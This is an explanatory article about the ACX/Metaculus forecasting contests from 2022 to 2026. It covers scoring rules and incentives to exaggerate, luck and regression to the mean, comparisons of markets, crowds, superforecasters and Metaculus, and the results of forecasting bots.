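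Another version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, this almost always picks the best forecaster. With 71 questions, though, at least 437 of the 508 entrants would win no lottery. The guarantee of honesty also holds only if learning the answer to one question would not change an entrant's beliefs about the others, which is clearly not true of the contest's questions on inflation and the Dow.

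Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the problem does not always fade in longer contests, even though luck evens out over many questions. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while all the others know nothing and stay close to 50%. When the true probabilities are all 90% or 10% and there are at least 32 events, the expert is more likely to win by moving every forecast 20 points towards 50% than by staying close to the truth. She is so far ahead that she can give up some of her expected score to make an upset less likely.

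They also prove a more reassuring result: under the quadratic score, two forecasters will both report roughly what they believe if each thinks the contest is close to even and is sufficiently unsure of the gap between their final scores. The theorem requires that gap to have a standard deviation of at least 4. If two forecasters always differ by 20 percentage points, the standard deviation is at most 0.2 per question, so they would need about 400 independent questions. More questions also tend to reveal who is better, so the contest stops being close.

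The 2022 contest used a log score and had 508 entrants and far fewer than 400 questions, so this result gives little reassurance about it. Monroe and colleagues expect even good forecasters to exaggerate in a large field, because winning requires beating every other entrant, and they cite Alexander's results as an example. It is unknown how many entrants exaggerated in 2022. Most had no realistic hope of winning, and many probably just wrote down what they thought.

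In a 2013 model cited by Witkowski and colleagues, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Forecasters in the model share some public information, and each also has some private information. Averaging gives the private information too little weight, and exaggeration, like extremizing, restores some of it.

### How much was luck

Luck would have played a large part even if everyone had been honest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions, scored by squared error. Each entrant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, upwards or downwards at random. The best entrant made no errors, and the worst missed by almost 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate entrants never won.

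The most accurate people give nearly identical forecasts and so get nearly identical scores. Less accurate people do worse on average, but their scores are more spread out, and in a large field a few will happen to err in the right direction. Suppose the true probability is 50% on all 100 questions. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 (lower is better). Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, but still beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time.

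Aldous's most striking result depends on some entrants being almost perfect, and nobody was in 2022. When he made everyone less accurate, with errors between 15 and 45 points, the better forecasters won more often than the worse ones, though the very best still won less often than one might expect. He also assumed that entrants made their errors independently, but he thought real forecasters would tend to be wrong in the same direction. That was especially likely in this contest because everyone had seen Alexander's numbers. When most entrants are wrong in the same direction, those who disagreed with them rise in the rankings together, whether or not they had good reasons.

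Alexander concluded that Kupyn probably won through a combination of skill and luck, since with 508 entries, someone could beat the markets by chance. That seems right. According to Astral Codex Ten, five of the 15 best entrants tried again the next year and averaged the 88th percentile, so they were clearly good, but not as good as their 2022 places suggested.

### Why the group comparisons depend on the measure

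Bold bets can also produce terrible entries. Neyman thinks such entries made politics and age seem to matter in the raw scores but not in the percentile ranks. If the entrant whose penalty was above 72 replaced one person in a group of 50 average entrants, the group's mean penalty would rise by about 0.7 points, a third of the superforecasters' lead over the crowd. Its mean percentile would fall by only one point, because an entrant can rank no lower than last, however large the penalty.

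Percentile ranks are better for comparing a typical liberal forecaster with a typical conservative one, but they discard the size of the differences between scores. The log score heavily penalizes extreme overconfidence because it is a serious fault in a forecaster. If one group had fewer disastrous entries, its members could have been more skilled, or fewer of them could have been gambling on first place. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so the safest reading is that the contest found no reliable difference by politics or age.

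Self-reported IQ correlated fairly well with raw scores, but with percentile ranks the effect appeared only when the organisers split people at 150. A commenter on *Crosspost ACX 2022 Prediction Contest Results* asked for the figures at 130, 140 and 160, to check whether Alexander had picked the cutoff because it showed an effect. Trying several cutoffs makes a chance result more likely, but probably not by enough to explain this one. Even if the organisers had tried 20, the usual correction would only raise the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.004.

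The bigger problem is that very high reported IQs may not reflect real differences in intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* later analysed a survey that had asked people for their IQ and also given them cognitive tests. The correlation between reported and tested IQ was 0.6 among people who reported less than 140, and about zero among those who reported more. Alexander suspected that even respectable tests stop working at around 135, and suggested treating any higher score as 135. If he is right, the 14 entrants who reported an IQ above 150 were not necessarily cleverer than those who reported 140, and their good results need some other explanation.

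## What later contests showed about the 2022 findings

Alexander repeated the contest in 2023 with fifty new questions, many more participants and different rules. Several of the 2022 findings did not hold up.

The 2023 contest had two modes. In Blind Mode, which closed on 10 January 2023, about 3,300 people forecast with at most five minutes of research per question and without looking at prediction markets or anyone else's answers. Alexander then released their forecasts. In Full Mode, which closed on 1 February, 460 people could study those forecasts, consult markets and research for as long as they liked. According to Metaculus, smaller changes included accepting only whole percentages from 1 to 99, which ruled out infinite penalties, and giving anyone who skipped a question an average score for it, whereas in 2022 a blank had counted as a copy of Alexander's forecast.

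Neyman scored the entries with Metaculus's scoring function instead of the plain log score. Higher scores are better, and the median entrant scores zero. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 323*, the best score was 0.275 and the worst was −2.185, so wrong forecasts could still lose far more points than correct ones could gain.

| Forecast | 2022 percentile | 2023 percentile |
|---|---|---|
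| Prediction markets | 99.5th | 89th |
| Simple average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Superforecasters' average | 97th | between the 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | not ranked | 98th |
| Metaculus | not ranked | 99.5th |
| Scott Alexander | 54th | 88th |

### Why the markets fell and the crowd rose

The 2022 market baseline had beaten all but two entrants even though most of its prices came from markets with fewer than ten traders. For 2023, Manifold opened a market on every question, and each attracted 80 to 1,500 traders, about 150 on average. These busier markets did worse than the simple average of the entrants. They also did worse than the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants, which led Alexander to write on Astral Codex Ten that the market mechanism seemed to be "subtracting value", though he suggested that someone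 double-check this.

People disputed whether the markets had won in 2022 through extra research or self-selection. Traders still had both advantages in 2023, but they lost to a crowd made up mostly of people who had spent five minutes or less on each question. Either explanation could still be right about 2022, but neither advantage is large enough to put markets ahead every year.

Comparing the two modes also gives a rough test of how much research helps. Full Mode entrants had unlimited time, other people's forecasts and up to three more weeks of news, yet their median score was almost exactly the same as in Blind Mode. Research may do little for a typical forecaster, or most Full Mode entrants may have done very little of it. However, the Full Mode winners were mostly experienced forecasters, while the Blind Mode winners were amateurs or people Alexander could not identify.

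The crowd's rise fits the idea that seeing Alexander's numbers had hurt its performance in 2022. Its larger size probably mattered less. Alexander also did much better once nobody could see his answers.

Luck could also explain much of this. The markets' lead in 2022 was uncertain, and chance can affect a result based on 50 questions at least as much as one based on 58. Since the markets won one year and the crowd won the next, the two contests give no good reason to expect either to win a third contest.

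Entrants made shared mistakes even though they forecast independently. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calculated that entrants on average gave Russia a 33% chance of capturing the city of Zaporizhzhia, and gave Ukraine a 44% chance of capturing Luhansk and a 34% chance of capturing Sevastopol. None of the three cities changed hands. Each forecast looks cautious by itself, but together they implied roughly an 80% chance that one side would take a major city from the other, ignoring the small chance that both would. Few people would have given such a high number if the form had asked that question directly.

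Answering 50% to every question scored clearly worse than the entrants' mean in 2022, but slightly better than the mean in 2023. Most entrants in 2023 could still have beaten that strategy, because a few very bad scores can drag down the mean. Several commenters blamed a few very confident errors, and one suspected that some entrants had answered 1% or 99% throughout to improve their chance of coming first.

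Alexander did not repeat his comparison of demographic groups, but a reader, Jordan Breffle, built an app for exploring the data. In that data, conservatives had forecast slightly worse, and people with more forecasting experience or higher SAT scores had forecast slightly better. Some commenters thought conservatives had done better because conservative answers correlated positively with scores, but Breffle explained that he had used the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, for which lower is better. No correlation was above 0.22, so even the strongest of these traits accounted for less than 5% of the variation in scores. That is close to the 2022 finding that such differences are small or absent.

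### Superforecasters and Metaculus

The small number of superforecasters in the 2022 contest probably explains part of their fall from the 84th percentile that year to the 70th in 2023. Only 12 took part in 2022, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the median of 12 people runs from the third-worst result to the third-best. In 2023 there were 56, so the 70th percentile is the better estimate of how a typical superforecaster compares with Alexander's readers, though it is still based on only one year's questions.

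In both years, the good forecasters' average did much better than their median and beat the average of the whole crowd. Alexander considered the win over the crowd nontrivial, because a larger crowd has more errors to cancel out. In 2023, the average of 56 good forecasters was more accurate than that of thousands of ordinary ones. Of the 2022 findings about groups, this one held up best.

Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, did slightly better than the other superforecasters' average. Alexander cautioned that this was not quite a team effort, since one member made the forecasts and ran them by the others, who did not object. He also had to trust that the forecasts dated from January, because the team could not enter officially for legal reasons and sent its numbers later.

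Metaculus outscored every other group. Its proprietary algorithm gives more weight to users who have been accurate in the past. Alexander's main conclusion was that Metaculus beats prediction markets, superforecasters, the wisdom of crowds and, probably most of the time, Samotsvety. He thought most individuals who outscored it had been lucky. He still considered markets and superforecasters useful because they are faster and easier to consult.

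One contest is not enough to support this conclusion. Metaculus placed at the 99.5th percentile in 2023, the same as the market baseline in 2022. The 2022 results could have equally suggested that markets beat everything, which would have been wrong about 2023. It is safer to conclude that weighting forecasters by their records helps, since averaging only the superforecasters is a crude way to do this and has beaten the simple average twice.

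The comparison was also not entirely fair. Alexander merged the two modes because their median scores were so similar, which he admitted was unprincipled. He scored the prediction markets at a point between their January and February results, so their prices could reflect news that Blind Mode entrants had not seen. Manifold lost despite this extra information, which makes its result look worse.

### What became of the 2022 winners

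Five of the top 15 entrants from 2022, out of 508, entered again. They placed at the 88th percentile on average, down from the 97th or above in 2022. This is regression to the mean. A score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, and the people at the top of a large field usually have plenty of both. They keep the skill the next year, but their luck is on average no better than anyone else's, so they tend to finish above the middle but below their earlier place.

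The size of the drop gives a rough idea of how much luck was involved. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 15 of 508 entrants are on average about 2.3 standard deviations above a typical entrant. If skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between people, half of that lead, about 1.15 standard deviations, should come from skill. That would put someone with ordinary luck the next year at about the 87th percentile. The actual result is consistent with skill accounting for half of the variation or somewhat more, though the five people who chose to return are a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative sample. Alexander similarly thought that most winners have the skill to reach about the 90th percentile and that luck accounts for the rest of their lead.

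People who expected high inflation did well on the 2022 questions, but in 2023 inflation fell faster than most entrants predicted. Someone who simply tended to predict high inflation would have looked skilled in 2022 through luck, then been wrong in 2023.

Two people who had done well in 2022 did at least as well in 2023. Ezra Karger, who had come 7th, outscored all but four entrants in both modes combined. Peter Wildeford, who had come 20th, came 12th in Full Mode and 65th in Blind Mode. Alexander thought Karger's result was mostly repeatable skill. Karger had started with Manifold's prices and the forecasts of superforecasters who gave between a 30% and an 80% chance that Bitcoin and the S&P 500 would rise. He treated more extreme answers as a sign of poor judgment, because nobody can predict the markets that well. He then adjusted the numbers where he strongly disagreed, moving six of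 them by more than 15 percentage points.

A commenter objected that Karger could see Metaculus's forecasts, which made outscoring Metaculus less impressive. Douglas Campbell, the founder of Insight Prediction, also beat Metaculus and had the highest score in the contest. He said he had mostly not done much research, but had consulted Metaculus on a few questions.

Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* that the scoring criteria were ambiguous and that a different reading produced different winners. Under the second reading, Karger came first in Full Mode and Wildeford second. The winner in Blind Mode was Adam, a software product manager who had originally come 8th but had the best score of anyone who answered all fifty questions.

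Adam's rise suggests that the two methods treated skipped questions differently. The original Blind Mode winner, data analyst Daniel M., had skipped the questions he knew nothing about and relied on intuition for the rest. He credited his success to luck and to absorbing a lot of information on Twitter. The correction covered individuals but included no new percentiles for the crowd, the markets or Metaculus, so it is unclear whether the group ranking would have changed.

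### The contests for 2024, 2025 and 2026

Metaculus took over as host in 2024. According to its *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), Metaculus recorded everyone's forecasts on 21 January and hid the combined forecast until February so that entrants could not copy it. It ranked entrants by the sum of their peer scores, which measure how much better or worse someone's log score is than the average of everyone else's on the same question.

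These rules would have suited another comparison of groups, but Alexander never published one. In *Open Thread 369* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2025), he named three winners who had answered his email: two quantitative traders in London and a German economics student who worked as a croupier. He gave no ranks for the crowd, Metaculus, the markets or the earlier winners.

A rematch between Metaculus and the markets would have been especially useful. A Manifold user who created a question on whether Manifold would beat Metaculus in 2024 argued that the site had been much smaller at the start of 2023 and had probably become more accurate since. The few people who bet on the question put the chance at 18%. Alexander had also hoped to compare Metaculus with Polymarket in 2025, to prove his thesis that Polymarket usually does worse, but he admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus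 Forecasting Contest* (2025) that they had never got around to arranging it.

Wildeford won the 2025 contest, which had 36 questions, 2,975 participants and a $10,000 prize pool, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). Alexander remarked that Wildeford regularly makes the top 20 or so. This is the best evidence of lasting skill in any of the contests, because Alexander had singled him out in the 2022 results, before his later successes. Two forecasting bots came 9th and 11th in 2025, but Alexander did not say how many bots had entered, so it is hard to judge how much of the bots' success was luck.

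Alexander again published no rank for the crowd, Metaculus or the markets, but one participant's figures give some idea of how the crowd did. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports a Brier score of 0.17 for the combined forecast of Metaculus users and 0.21 for the blog's author. Lower is better, and answering 50% throughout would give 0.25. The author was 218th of 4,557 on the Metaculus leaderboard, or about the 95th percentile, so the combined forecast probably ranked higher. The comparison is loose, because the leaderboard covers more people than the official contest and uses a different score. Despite ranking that high, the author was closer to the truth than the combined forecast on only 13 of the 32 yes-or-no questions.

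The retrospective also gives evidence for and against the approach of Skerry, a 2022 prizewinner who advised giving extra weight to "no change". The author outscored the crowd by doubting that the US government would double deportations in a year, since bureaucracies rarely double their output that fast. But similar reasoning about living standards in Argentina led to one of the author's worst forecasts, because the official poverty rate moved much faster than living standards usually do.

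Readers suggested all the questions for the 2026 contest. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) set a deadline of 17 January for forecasts that count towards the ranking and invited people to enter bots alongside their own accounts. The final ranking can't be determined until the year is over.

A team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's FutureEval comparison for summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the difference statistically insignificant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.
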